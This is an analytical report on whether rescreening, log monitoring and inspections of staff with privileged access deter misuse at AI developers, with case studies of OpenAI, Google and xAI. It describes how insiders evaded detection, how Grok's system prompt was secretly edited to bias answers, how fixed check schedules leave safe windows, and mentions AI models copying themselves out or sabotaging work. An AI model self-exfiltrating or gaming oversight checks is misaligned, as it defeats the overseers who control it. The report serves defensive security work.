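# Do periodic checks on staff with privileged access reduce misuse of AI systems?

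## Privileged access, misuse and the kinds of check

Privileged access is permission to reach or change parts of an AI system that ordinary users and most staff cannot. At companies that build large AI models, some employees and contractors can copy a model's files, use unreleased versions, rewrite a chatbot's standing instructions or read what its users typed. Companies need people to do this work and have to trust them with the access, but many organisations also carry out checks. A check is any screening, test, audit or review of a person, or of that person's activity, after access has begun. Examples include repeat background investigations, desk searches and automated reviews of records showing who opened which file.

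It is unclear whether checks reduce misuse. If a company starts checking staff and then finds fewer offenders, the checks may have deterred misuse, or may only have taught offenders which route to avoid. Most of the evidence also comes from other settings (workplace drug testing, security vetting, reviews of access records, audit experiments), where the temptations and the ways of hiding misconduct differ from those at an AI developer. Even in its usual settings, personnel security, the practice of managing risk from trusted people, has a weak evidence base. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025), the former of whom used to run the British government's centre for protective security, concede that many of the field's customs and processes have little empirical support.

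### Who holds privileged access

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without the developer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), allows direct access to the weights only for systems used to train the model, run it, fine-tune it (train it further on new material) or research its internal workings. An engineer who maintains the training servers, for example, has direct access.

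A larger group can use a model without being able to copy it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, distinguish people who can only send a model requests from people who can fine-tune it and people who can reach the weights. They want developers to tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors are in each tier. Even the lowest tier is privileged when the public has no access to the model. Anthropic, for instance, used an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. During those weeks, an employee with a login could use a tool that no customer had and that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

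Privileged access remains a concern after a model is released. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses "unreleased" only for models that are available exclusively, or almost exclusively, to the developer. It puts models that do privileged work inside the company in a separate group, whether or not the public can also use them. Staff may also have a version of a public model with reduced safeguards. The usual example is the "helpful-only" model, which complies with every request, including harmful ones (Stix and colleagues, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, 2025). Safety testers need such a version to find out what the model could do if misused, but they could also misuse it themselves.

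A more ordinary kind of access is to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. A product engineer who can edit it can change the answers that every user gets by adding one line. Staff may also have access to user data, and a support engineer who can open a customer's conversations to trace a fault can also open an ex-partner's. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) raises the possibility of an internal AI system with full access to users' behaviour, emotional responses and social connections. Staff who could query such a system could learn a good deal about someone without opening any of their conversations.

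Some people with privileged access work outside the developer. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, uses "insider" for anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, so the term includes contractors, vendors and former staff. METR, an outside group that evaluates models, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before OpenAI released it. A bank that runs a customer chatbot on another company's model also has insiders, who usually cannot access the weights but can change the system prompt and read customers' messages.

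### Misuse, theft and carelessness

Insider misuse is the deliberate use of authorised access for a purpose the organisation has not authorised. It includes theft, sabotage and private use, and ranges widely in seriousness. Stix and colleagues imagine a grave case in which a rogue employee makes subtle changes to training data so that the next model, and the models descended from it, stay loyal to that employee. A much less serious case is an employee running a side business on an unreleased model at the company's expense. A single figure for "misuse" can mislead, because a check might stop many side businesses without stopping any sabotage.

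Stealing secrets about an AI system is a different act from misusing the system. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), separates a model's weights from "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make models better. A thief with the weights can run the model immediately, while one with a training recipe still needs computers, data and skilled engineers but can then apply it to one model after another. Copying the weights counts as both theft and misuse because the thief gets the system itself, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the stolen system may have none of the developer's safeguards.

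The most important consideration in designing checks is how weights and insights could each leak. The weights are a very large file on a limited set of servers, and moving them ought to leave a record, so reviewing computer records is a sensible way to guard against their loss. Such reviews are nearly useless for protecting an insight, which may be small enough to pass on in a chat at a party, an example given by participants in the RAND workshop.

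Official definitions usually include carelessness, so it also has to be separated from deliberate misuse. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) collects several of these definitions, which cover harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". That breadth is useful to a security department, which has to deal with the harm either way, but much less useful for studying checks, since fear of discovery can hardly restrain people who don't know they are doing anything wrong. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. An engineer who copies code to a personal laptop to finish a job at home breaks the rules deliberately but for the company's purposes, which is negligence in CISA's terms. The computer records the same transfer as it would for a thief, so a count of suspicious transfers includes both cases until somebody asks the engineer why.

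### What each check observes

Rescreening repeats the background investigation at set intervals or after a trigger such as a change of role. Maryland DoIT's *Personnel Security Standard* requires state agencies to rescreen people when new duties bring a new or higher level of risk, and otherwise at least every three years. The investigator checks a person's record, typically criminal history and sometimes debts or troubling associations, for signs that the person might be open to temptation or pressure. This record doesn't show what the person has done on the company's systems.

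Drug tests and polygraphs are even further removed from the act of misuse. A urine test detects traces of a substance in the body. A polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses the recordings to judge whether the answers are true. Drug testing is relevant here mainly because employers have done so much of it, often at random, that there is a long record of how people respond when they know they may be checked. But a drug test detects the behaviour it is meant to stop, or at least its residue, and no bodily test exists for misuse of an AI system. Results from drug testing are therefore useful as evidence of how people respond to the risk of discovery, but not of how well a check would detect AI misuse.

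Access-log monitoring, in which people or software review records of what each person did on a system, comes closest to examining the misuse itself. In the version that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, software learns each user's normal pattern and raises an alert when the user departs markedly from it, such as by suddenly opening much more data. However, reviewers can see only what the system records, and an unauthorised request to a model may look much like an authorised one, for example when a researcher's job is to ask a helpful-only model for dangerous things and their log is full of such requests.

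For physical inspection, the RAND report proposes spot checks of workspaces and devices, and deeper examinations in which technicians take selected machines apart to look for hidden radios or keystroke recorders. Against more capable adversaries, it adds searches of people leaving secure rooms. It also suggests compulsory holidays for staff with high privileges, because whoever covers their work may notice something they were hiding.

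### When the check comes

Any of these checks can run on different timetables, and the timetable may matter as much as the type of check. Fixed-interval checks cover all staff, but people can work out the dates, which gives them time to conceal misuse beforehand and a known period without checks afterwards. Random testing selects people by chance, so nobody can predict when they will be checked. If a company draws ten names out of 100 each month, with everyone eligible every time, a given employee has about a 72 per cent chance of being checked at least once in a year. That is lower coverage than an annual check of everybody, but an employee could be checked in any month.

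A triggered check follows an event such as a promotion, a colleague's report or an alert from the monitoring software. It concentrates effort where suspicion already exists, so its results are weak evidence about the rest of the staff. Continuous checks are, in practice, done by software that reads logs all the time. Many organisations would use several timetables at once. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues, for example, moves from periodic checks on staff with the least sensitive access to intensive monitoring of those with the most. This is reasonable security, but it makes the results harder to interpret, because more triggered checks in a year will tend to uncover more offenders even if nobody's conduct has changed.

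### Four explanations for the same fall

Imagine a team of 100 engineers with access to an unreleased model. Eight of them each use it for private purposes once a year, so the base rate, the share of staff who misuse their access, is 8 per cent. The company reviews everybody's log once a year. Its detection probability, the chance that it discovers a given act of misuse, is one half, and it never accuses an innocent person (a generous assumption). In the first year it finds four people. The positivity rate, the share of tests that come back positive, is 4 per cent, half the base rate. In the second year it finds two people.

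The company would probably call this a success, but it could be described in at least four other ways, only some of which are successes. Suppose the company only warns the people it finds and leaves their access alone, except in cases of removal.

Deterrence means that a person who would otherwise have misused access refrains because they might be caught. In this version, four of the eight hear about the first review, worry about losing their jobs, and stop. Removal means that misuse falls because the people whom the check exposes lose their access. In that version, the company fires the four it found and replaces them with honest engineers, while the other four carry on as before.

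Selection is a change in who applies, stays or takes the test, which alters measured misuse without altering anyone's behaviour. For example, the company might excuse its 50 most senior engineers from the second review, including four of the eight offenders. Displacement is misuse moving to another method, time, system or person because the organisation checks one route. This would happen if four of the eight offenders switched to a test server whose logs nobody reads.

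| Between the two reviews | People still misusing access | Of these, within reach of the review | Found in year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence: four stop | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Removal: four lose access | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Selection: four escape testing | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Displacement: four change route | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The last column is often all that a company can see, and luck could also produce the figures in it. If all eight offenders behave exactly as before, and the review has an even chance of finding each of them, it will find two or fewer in about one year out of seven. The positivity rate can also fall without any change in conduct. If the company had doubled the number of people under review by adding 100 engineers who misuse nothing, it would have found four offenders in 200 instead of four in 100, halving the rate.

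Selection can still benefit an employer, who is better off never hiring a spy. Martin and Mercer count it as deterrence when a security regime discourages bad actors from applying for a job. But the spy may simply apply to a laxer company, so it helps to distinguish selection from a change in behaviour. Checks can also have a spillover benefit, the opposite of displacement, in which misuse falls on routes that the organisation does not check. For example, an engineer who gives up private use of the model for fear of the log review might also stop reading customers' conversations, not knowing that nobody checks for that.

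### Types of insider

The expected size of each effect depends on who is misusing the system. Opportunists want something for themselves and take it because it is easy. *Categories of Insider Threats*, published by INSA, a US association for the intelligence and national security field, classes this as insider fraud, the improper use of an organisation's information or systems for personal gain. Someone who secretly sells time on an unreleased model to a friend's company would fit this category. Such a person could lose their salary and isn't acting for a cause, so they have good reason to care about the odds of being caught.

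Aggrieved employees want to get even. CISA lists missed promotions, bonuses and recognition, as well as dismissal, as typical causes. Managers and colleagues may notice the grudge growing, which can be grounds for a triggered check. But an employer has few penalties left to deter someone who is already leaving.

Ideologues act for a cause. One might publish a model's weights in the belief that everyone should have them, or edit a system prompt to favour a political party. They may have sound finances and no criminal record, and some will accept being discovered or even want the publicity.

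Agents of a foreign state may already be working for that state when they join a company, or may be recruited or coerced later. Martin and Mercer rate insiders directed by a capable outside power as able to do the most harm, and Delaney and colleagues think that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk from them. Such agents can have professional help preparing for the specific checks their employer runs. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that no company can deal with threats from states alone, and they include vetting for access to sensitive AI capabilities among the areas where companies and governments should work together.

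Insiders can move from one type to another. An engineer with a grudge is a natural target for a recruiter, and CISA describes cases in which outsiders enlist an insider to help with fraud, theft or espionage. According to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders became active only after they had joined, and deliberate infiltration is less common. This is the main argument for checking people again after hiring them. However, it rests on known cases, and competent infiltrators are the insiders least likely to be discovered.

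## What AI developers do now and what known cases show

The most detailed public plan for rechecking staff at AI companies is the draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues released in March 2026. They want companies to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, which means having protection that could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. The standard is voluntary. Its acknowledgements list senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

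### The draft standard's five levels

Under the draft, a company would give every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on how close the job comes to the most capable models and the systems that protect them. The levels run from 1, for ordinary office access, to 5, for custodians of the weights. Staff at every level fill in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance questionnaire, and the company checks their answers against the sources a private employer may lawfully consult. Further requirements increase with the level.

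| Sensitivity level | Background screening | What the person also accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form (repeated every 18 months at level 1) | A non-disclosure agreement and notice of monitoring |
| 3 | Disclosure form | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Form, plus interviews with the person and their referees | Notice of travel, two-person approval for critical operations |
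| 5 | As level 4, repeated every 13 months | Special rules for weight custodians, restrictions after leaving |

A move to a more sensitive role, or a warning from continuous monitoring, brings the next rescreening forward. Otherwise, the top and bottom levels differ little, with rescreening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. Someone who becomes a risk at a random moment would wait nine months on average for the next rescreening at level 1, and six and a half months at level 5. Thiergart and colleagues take the intervals from a separate framework document and give no evidence that rescreening every 13 months catches or deters more people than rescreening every 18.

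Neither interval is short enough to interrupt a theft in progress. Gekker and colleagues point out that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. At most, scheduled rescreening can reveal an employee's growing weakness, such as heavy debt, before the employee acts on it.

The draft therefore relies heavily on other measures. Monitoring increases from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits at levels 1 and 2 to close observation of what level 5 staff do on closed-off systems. The draft also requires two people, at least one of them a level 5 custodian, to approve critical operations on the weights, and it bars anyone from being alone in the rooms that house the most sensitive equipment. Thiergart and colleagues justify the two-person rule partly by the weakness of private vetting against sophisticated adversaries. This is sensible, but a developer that adopted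 all the measures at once would learn very little about whether rescreening reduces misuse, because any fall could equally come from the two-person rule or the monitoring.

The paper describes its vetting scheme as the closest a private company can feasibly get to a government clearance, and lists as an open question whether any private scheme can be good enough. Companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers to close the gap.

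### What governments and researchers ask for

According to Gekker and colleagues, a standard commercial check by a private employer covers criminal records and past employment. A government investigation can also examine finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and social media, and lying to the investigator can have legal consequences beyond losing the job. Their agenda, published in July 2026, calls for AI companies to update background checks periodically and whenever someone's access changes significantly. The experts they consulted ranked enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness but did not place them among the ten most important priorities. These rankings are informed opinion, because nobody had outcome data to base them on.

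The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure advanced AI. That deadline passed in early October. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, as well as shared threat intelligence and joint security exercises. The memorandum doesn't specify which staff the government would vet, how deeply or how often, and it gives companies no new legal power to investigate their own employees.

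Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to protect against insider threats, including AI models that copy themselves to outside systems or sabotage work. An appendix lists background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased model weights. It sets no interval for repeating these checks, so a company could comply by checking people once.

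US state laws are looser still. Delaney and colleagues note that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, but set no minimum standard for doing so. They propose that developers tell regulators how they vet people for high-risk roles, what security violations have occurred (malicious or not), how they handle staff who raise concerns, and how many people they flagged in the reporting period. Developers would file this information confidentially, because the details could help a malicious insider.

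The count of flagged staff would improve on current practice, but it would be easy to misread. Delaney and colleagues treat a low count as reassuring if the vetting is thorough and deterrence is strong. A regulator would need independent evidence of both, because careless checks or displacement could produce the same low count.

### What developers disclose

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is a set of safeguards for models that could seriously help someone build weapons of mass destruction. In a February 2026 risk report quoted by Delaney and colleagues, the company stated that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope for ASL-3" because defending against them would take more security investment than it had yet achieved. The standard example is an insider working with a foreign intelligence service. The statement doesn't cover which checks Anthropic runs on its staff, or how often.

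OpenAI says its security programme covers threats from insiders to nation states, but again doesn't say who gets checked or when, so outsiders mostly have to guess. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing Security Level 2 and moving into Level 3, which she associates with advanced criminal groups and insider threats. She said no company states this publicly.

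No AI developer is known to have published outcome data on its checks, which would include at least how many people it checked, how many it found misusing access, and how those numbers changed when it changed the checks. If developers adopted Delaney and colleagues' proposal, regulators would see some of these figures, but the public would not. For now, the evidence from AI companies consists of incidents that became public.

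### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which remains an allegation. He had entered no plea when a judge ordered him held as a flight risk ten days after his arrest, and his attorney denies any foreign involvement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026).

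The engineer accused of planting a recording device in OpenAI's offices allegedly began by looking up ordinary office information. According to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, the complaint describes queries to a "productivity tool" about building addresses, meeting rooms, calendars and where executives met outside partners. The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* reports that the tool was an AI agent and that the queries ran for about a month until 16 September. Prosecutors later added that he had asked an internal OpenAI tool about meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and Humain, a Saudi state AI company, and had opened a folder named "Saudi Gov Docs", according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. In the last week of September, a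 chatbot account linked to his spouse was allegedly used to ask how to build, hide and remotely access a recorder.

A specialist team found the device while searching the room for surveillance equipment, according to OpenAI's account in Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026). India TV's *Saudi man planted recording device at OpenAI HQ in US* calls the search a routine sweep. If that is right, this is the best public example of a periodic check catching insider misconduct at an AI company, and it did so quickly, since investigators think the recorder had been there for about two days. The speed may have been partly luck. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often it sweeps its rooms, but a weekly sweep would find a new device within two days only about 29 per cent of the time.

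The sweep found a recording device but did not identify who had placed it. According to KSAT's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the room had no camera when someone installed the device, but footage from elsewhere in the office allegedly showed Alfozan near the room half a dozen times, although he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and on 5 October it allegedly filmed him looking behind the television. The company credits its own AI models with identifying him. Adam Pilton, a security adviser interviewed for Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee*, thinks that people did the main investigative work. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed what the models contributed, as Freedom Bunker's *OpenAI Says Employee Planted “Sophisticated” Recording Device In Office* (2026) notes. The case is therefore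 poor evidence for automated detection of insiders, though not necessarily for room searches.

It is unclear whether rescreening would have helped. Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025. On the draft standard's 18-month schedule, his first rescreening would have fallen in January 2027, long after the alleged offence. On the 13-month schedule, it would have fallen in August 2026, around the time the office queries allegedly began. An investigator might then have asked about foreign contacts. Prosecutors cite his frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. But a private investigator cannot read an employee's WhatsApp messages, and someone planning to spy could leave the contact off the form. Even if he had disclosed the contact, it might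 have seemed unremarkable for a Saudi engineer with professional ties to the country.

Access-log monitoring had a better chance, at least in principle, because the alleged queries to the company's own tools should have left a record. But employees routinely ask about meeting rooms, so a reviewer would have needed to notice that a product engineer kept asking about executives' meetings that he had no part in. Software that alerted on this pattern would probably also flag many assistants and event planners. The questions about building a recorder went through a spouse's account, which the employer might have had no reason to review.

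OpenAI has found no sign that Alfozan improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. The alleged target was conversation in a conference room, where a recorder can pick up research plans and business secrets that log reviews do little to protect.

### Trade secrets at Google

In the second case, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. According to Gekker and colleagues, he took thousands of pages to benefit China, including designs for custom hardware and software for training advanced AI.

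According to the federal indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The conversion helped him avoid immediate detection, presumably because the uploaded files no longer resembled the originals. He did this for about a year from May 2022, while taking up a senior role at one Chinese technology company and then founding another. The indictment also describes a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as though he was at work when he was in China.

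In December 2023, Google noticed another upload by Ding and questioned him. He said he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. At the end of that month, Google learned that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Its investigators searched his past network activity only after this, and discovered the larger theft when they found the earlier uploads.

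The evidence had been in Google's records for well over a year. A periodic review of uploads to personal accounts could have found it if the reviewer had looked at the volume and destination of the files rather than relying on matching their contents. Of the known cases, this one most strongly supports access-log monitoring. It also shows that monitoring depends heavily on follow-up, because when Google did notice an upload, it initially accepted only an explanation and a signature.

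Rescreening looks less promising, though not useless. The uploads lasted about a year, so someone rescreened every 13 months could have started and finished between two checks. But Ding's outside business interests continued after the uploads stopped, and a question about second jobs, backed by a search of Chinese company records, might have revealed them. That would have been too late to prevent the copying but perhaps early enough to remove him before he resigned.

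### Prompt changes at xAI

Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, involved the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. In February 2025, users who asked Grok for its instructions found one to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. The company reversed the change.

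In May 2025, Grok's replies to unrelated questions began to mention claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3.15 am Pacific time, bypassing the company's review process for such edits. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

The public exposed both changes, the second within hours. No realistic schedule of checks on staff would have caught them faster. A background investigation would also have had little to find, particularly in February, when by the company's account the employee meant well. The natural safeguard is to require a second person to approve an edit before it takes effect, as xAI evidently recognised. Checks on staff could still help afterwards, since the company can use a log of edits to identify who made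 the change and withdraw that person's access.

The change was discovered quickly because Grok raised the same subject even in conversations about baseball. An insider who tilted its answers only slightly, and on only one subject, could have gone unnoticed for much longer. xAI is also the only source for the claim that the change was "unauthorised". The company didn't name the person responsible for the May change or explain how they had got round the review.

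### Why known cases are a biased sample

No background recheck exposed any of these four incidents. That doesn't show that rechecks don't work, because a successful one would probably never become public. If a company rescreened an engineer, found large hidden debts and quietly moved the engineer to a job without access to the weights, there would be no arrest, trial or statement. Deterrence also goes unrecorded, because an engineer who considers copying a file and decides against it leaves nothing for a journalist or prosecutor to find.

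Known cases also overrepresent conspicuous misuse, because it is easier to detect. Suppose insiders commit ten conspicuous acts, like the Grok changes, and ten quiet ones, like reading an acquaintance's conversations. If companies discover 80 per cent of the conspicuous acts and 5 per cent of the quiet ones, about 94 per cent of the known acts will be conspicuous, although the true share is half. A developer that designed its checks around the known cases would therefore neglect quiet misuse.

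Companies mostly decide which cases of misuse to reveal. The exceptions are cases that lead to criminal charges, which are on the public record, and cases where a chatbot misbehaves in front of millions of users and the company has to explain why. If an employee runs a private business on an unreleased model, the company can fire them without telling the public. New laws will not change this much. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but most private use and petty snooping would fall far below that threshold.

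The known cases show that people inside AI companies have stolen secrets and that staff have altered a public chatbot without permission. They can also reveal specific weaknesses, such as Google's failure to look back through its own records sooner. But they can't be used to estimate how often misuse happens or how much of it is detected.

### Legal limits in California

Many leading developers are headquartered in California, which restricts the background reports employers can buy. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer must notify the employee in writing and obtain written consent before ordering a report. The report generally cannot include convictions more than seven years old. Other laws affect monitoring, as California gives employees rights over the personal data that large companies collect about them, and Illinois requires consent before a company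 takes fingerprints or face scans. Thiergart and colleagues list the feasibility of monitoring in both states as an unsolved problem.

These laws make rescreening slower and more expensive but don't forbid it. A company can generally reserve its most sensitive roles for people who agree to the reports. Advance notice does little to weaken a check of someone's record, because they can't change that record in a week. Notice would weaken a surprise inspection of a desk or company laptop more, but the California Act covers purchased reports, not such searches.

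The Act exempts reports that an employer orders because it suspects the person of wrongdoing, so a triggered check is legally easier than a scheduled or random one. A developer that took the easiest legal route would mainly investigate people it already suspected.

### Foreign researchers

AI companies recruit from all over the world, and rechecks could fall hardest on staff from abroad. An investigator in San Francisco can verify a degree from Ohio more easily than ten years of employment in Tehran or Shanghai. Thiergart and colleagues have no settled standard for screening people who aren't US citizens. If a company treats gaps in the record as grounds for suspicion, it will suspect foreign staff more often for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Some foreign staff will leave, and some candidates will never apply. Gekker and colleagues concede that overly strict personnel security can slow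 research and put off talented people.

The recorder case has probably made this harder to discuss calmly. Alfozan and Ding are both foreign nationals, but two people are too few to support a conclusion about the industry's many thousands of foreign staff. A focus on foreigners can also seem justified when it isn't, because a company that searches one group more closely will find more offenders in it even if every group offends at the same rate.

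An article in Just Security argues for a middle course between ignoring the risk and excluding foreign talent. Companies that handle export-controlled technology already use technology control plans, which set out what foreign staff may work on and how the company keeps controlled material separate. AI developers could adapt these plans. This seems better than general suspicion of foreigners because it ties restrictions to specific information. However, the plans may be difficult to apply to a general-purpose model. In the article's example, a safety test on chemical or biological weapons could release controlled information to whoever runs it, so restricting access might exclude foreign researchers from some of the most important safety work.

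### The fear of silencing safety staff

Another objection is that a company could use its checks against employees who criticise it. Safety researchers often need to read widely inside a company, compare what different teams know and write down their concerns. In an access log, this can look much like gathering material to steal. Weapons scientists at US national laboratories raised a related worry about their employers' motives when the government introduced polygraphs.

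OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, in autumn 2026 for what it described as "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Freedom Bunker reports that the three published an open letter denying that they had mishandled anything or leaked to the press, and warning that abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized". In a memo, OpenAI said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Nobody has reported a connection between these dismissals and the recorder.

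It isn't clear from the public record who is right. OpenAI hasn't released the evidence behind its decision, and it may have good reasons not to, such as protecting the privacy of the people involved. But the chilling effect depends more on what colleagues believe happened than on what actually did. If other researchers conclude that opening the wrong document could end their careers, they may stop looking into problems that the company needs to know about. Recorded cases of suspicious access would then fall, and management could easily mistake the drop for better security.

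Some companies might reasonably answer that they can't exempt safety staff from checks, because these researchers often use helpful-only models and other dangerous tools, and a thief could claim to be a whistleblower. Limiting the discretion of the people who run the checks is more promising. If a lottery chooses whose logs to review, a manager can't use routine checks to single out a critic. The company could also let someone outside the employee's chain of command decide what a finding means, and put in writing which kinds of internal reading and reporting it permits. None of this would protect a researcher from a triggered investigation requested by a hostile manager, so those investigations need the closest independent scrutiny.

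## How the chance of being caught changes behaviour

AI developers publish no figures on how well their checks work, so the case that checks deter misuse must rest on theory and on evidence from other settings. Much of the theory goes back to *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay that the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker treated offending as a choice like any other, in which people weigh what they could gain against what they could lose.

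### The decision to misuse access

In Becker's model, a person commits an offence if it offers more expected satisfaction than other uses of the same time. Let Y be the gain from the offence, including any pleasure in it, f the punishment expressed in money, and p the chance of being caught and punished. The offender gets Y either way and pays f only if caught, so the expected satisfaction is

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

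where U converts money into satisfaction. For somebody who values a gamble at its average payout, the offence is worth Y − pf. If the alternative is simply to do nothing, that person refrains when Y is smaller than pf, or when the gain is smaller than the chance of being caught times the loss.

Suppose an engineer could make $5,000 by running a side business on an unreleased model, and would lose $200,000 in pay and shares if dismissed for it. The expected loss equals the gain when the chance of being caught is 2.5 per cent (5,000 divided by 200,000). An engineer who puts the chance at 10 per cent faces an expected loss of $20,000 and refrains. At 1 per cent, the expected loss is $2,000 and the side business looks worthwhile.

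Deterrence depends on how likely engineers think they are to be caught. Reviewing every log would deter nobody if staff had never heard of the reviews, while a convincing announcement could deter many people even if the company reviewed almost nothing. This is one reason to tell staff about monitoring, as the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires. But a bluff is hard to keep up, because engineers who break small rules for a year without consequences will probably decide they are less likely to be caught than they had thought.

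An employer can try to raise either the chance of being caught or the punishment. In the simple version of the model these are interchangeable, because doubling either one doubles the expected punishment. Becker shows that they differ once people like or dislike risk. Raising the chance deters people who like risk more than an equal percentage increase in the punishment does, and the reverse is true of people who dislike it. Becker also reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance matters more, which in this model implies that offenders like risk. Two early studies of seven felonies across American states, which Becker cites, also usually found that the chance mattered more.

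Those studies are weaker evidence than they look. They measured the chance of punishment as convictions divided by offences, so a state that overcounted its crimes would appear to have both more crime and a lower chance of conviction, even if the two were unrelated. States with a lot of crime may also solve less of it because their police are overstretched.

An AI developer has a simpler reason to concentrate on the chance of being caught, because the penalties it can impose are limited. Dismissal is usually the worst it can do by itself, although serious cases can go to prosecutors. Becker points out that because catching people is expensive, a society would minimise its losses with a tiny chance of conviction and an enormous penalty if offenders were neutral about risk. A private employer has no such penalty, and even dismissal may not be a credible threat. Becker notes that judges and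 juries may be unwilling to convict, and a manager may similarly look for reasons not to fire a valued researcher over private use of a model.

### How the chance builds up over time

A company chooses how often to check, but it has less control over whether a check finds anything. Let q be the chance that a person is checked in a given period, and d the chance that a check reveals the misuse if there is any. The chance of discovery in one period is qd, and the chance of escaping is 1 − qd. If each period is independent of the others, the chance of escaping for n periods in a row is (1 − qd) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of being caught at least once is therefore

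1 − (1 − qd)^n

If an engineer who keeps misusing their access has a 50 per cent chance of a log review each year (q = 0.5), and a review recognises the misuse one time in five (d = 0.2), the chance of discovery is 10 per cent in the first year. Over five years it rises to about 41 per cent (1 − 0.9^5). Even a fairly weak check can therefore catch a good share of people who persist in misuse.

An engineer deciding whether to continue for another year should compare that year's gain with that year's 10 per cent risk, not with the 41 per cent risk over five years. The 41 per cent figure also assumes that a reviewer who misses the misuse once has a fresh one-in-five chance next time. If reviewers instead always recognise one fifth of the methods that people use and never recognise the rest, a single review still succeeds one time in five on average, but the chance of discovery over five years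 falls to about 19 per cent and would never exceed 20 per cent, even over a longer period. This fixed pattern is probably closer to the truth for automated log monitoring, since software that misses a pattern of misuse will keep missing it unless somebody changes the software.

The formula also gives very different results for a single act. Suppose an engineer copies a file once, the trace stays on the system for three days, and the company makes one check a year on a random date. The chance that the check falls within those three days is 3 in 365, so even a reviewer who never misses anything has only about a 0.8 per cent chance of catching the engineer. If the reviewer recognises the act one time in five, the chance is below 0.2 per cent. These odds would not deter the engineer with $200,000 to lose from a theft worth $5,000.

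More frequent checks raise the chance of discovery only slowly. A developer would need about 13 random checks a year, each of them perfect, to have a 10 per cent chance of finding that three-day trace. If it kept the record for 90 days instead of three, a single check would raise the chance to about 25 per cent. Storage is cheap compared with reviewers, so a developer that wants to deter single acts should probably keep records for longer before it hires more people to read them, although the Ding case showed that somebody still has to read them.

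### Fixed or random dates

If evidence of copying lasts three days, an engineer facing a fixed annual check only has to avoid copying anything in the three days before the check. A lottery that checks each person exactly once a year has a milder form of this weakness, because somebody checked in February is safe until the following January. Only a lottery that returns people to the draw immediately after each check leaves no safe period.

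Game theorists have studied the problem as an "inspection game", in which neither side wants to be predictable. The employee misuses access if the employer never checks, but behaves if the employer always checks, and the employer is then tempted to stop paying for checks that find nothing. The game reaches equilibrium only when both sides act partly at random. For the engineer above, the employer checks just often enough to make the engineer indifferent between misusing access and behaving, which is 2.5 per cent of the time if checks always detect misuse. If a check costs the employer $500 and catching misuse saves $25,000, the engineer misuses access 2 per cent of the time, which makes the employer indifferent between checking and not checking.

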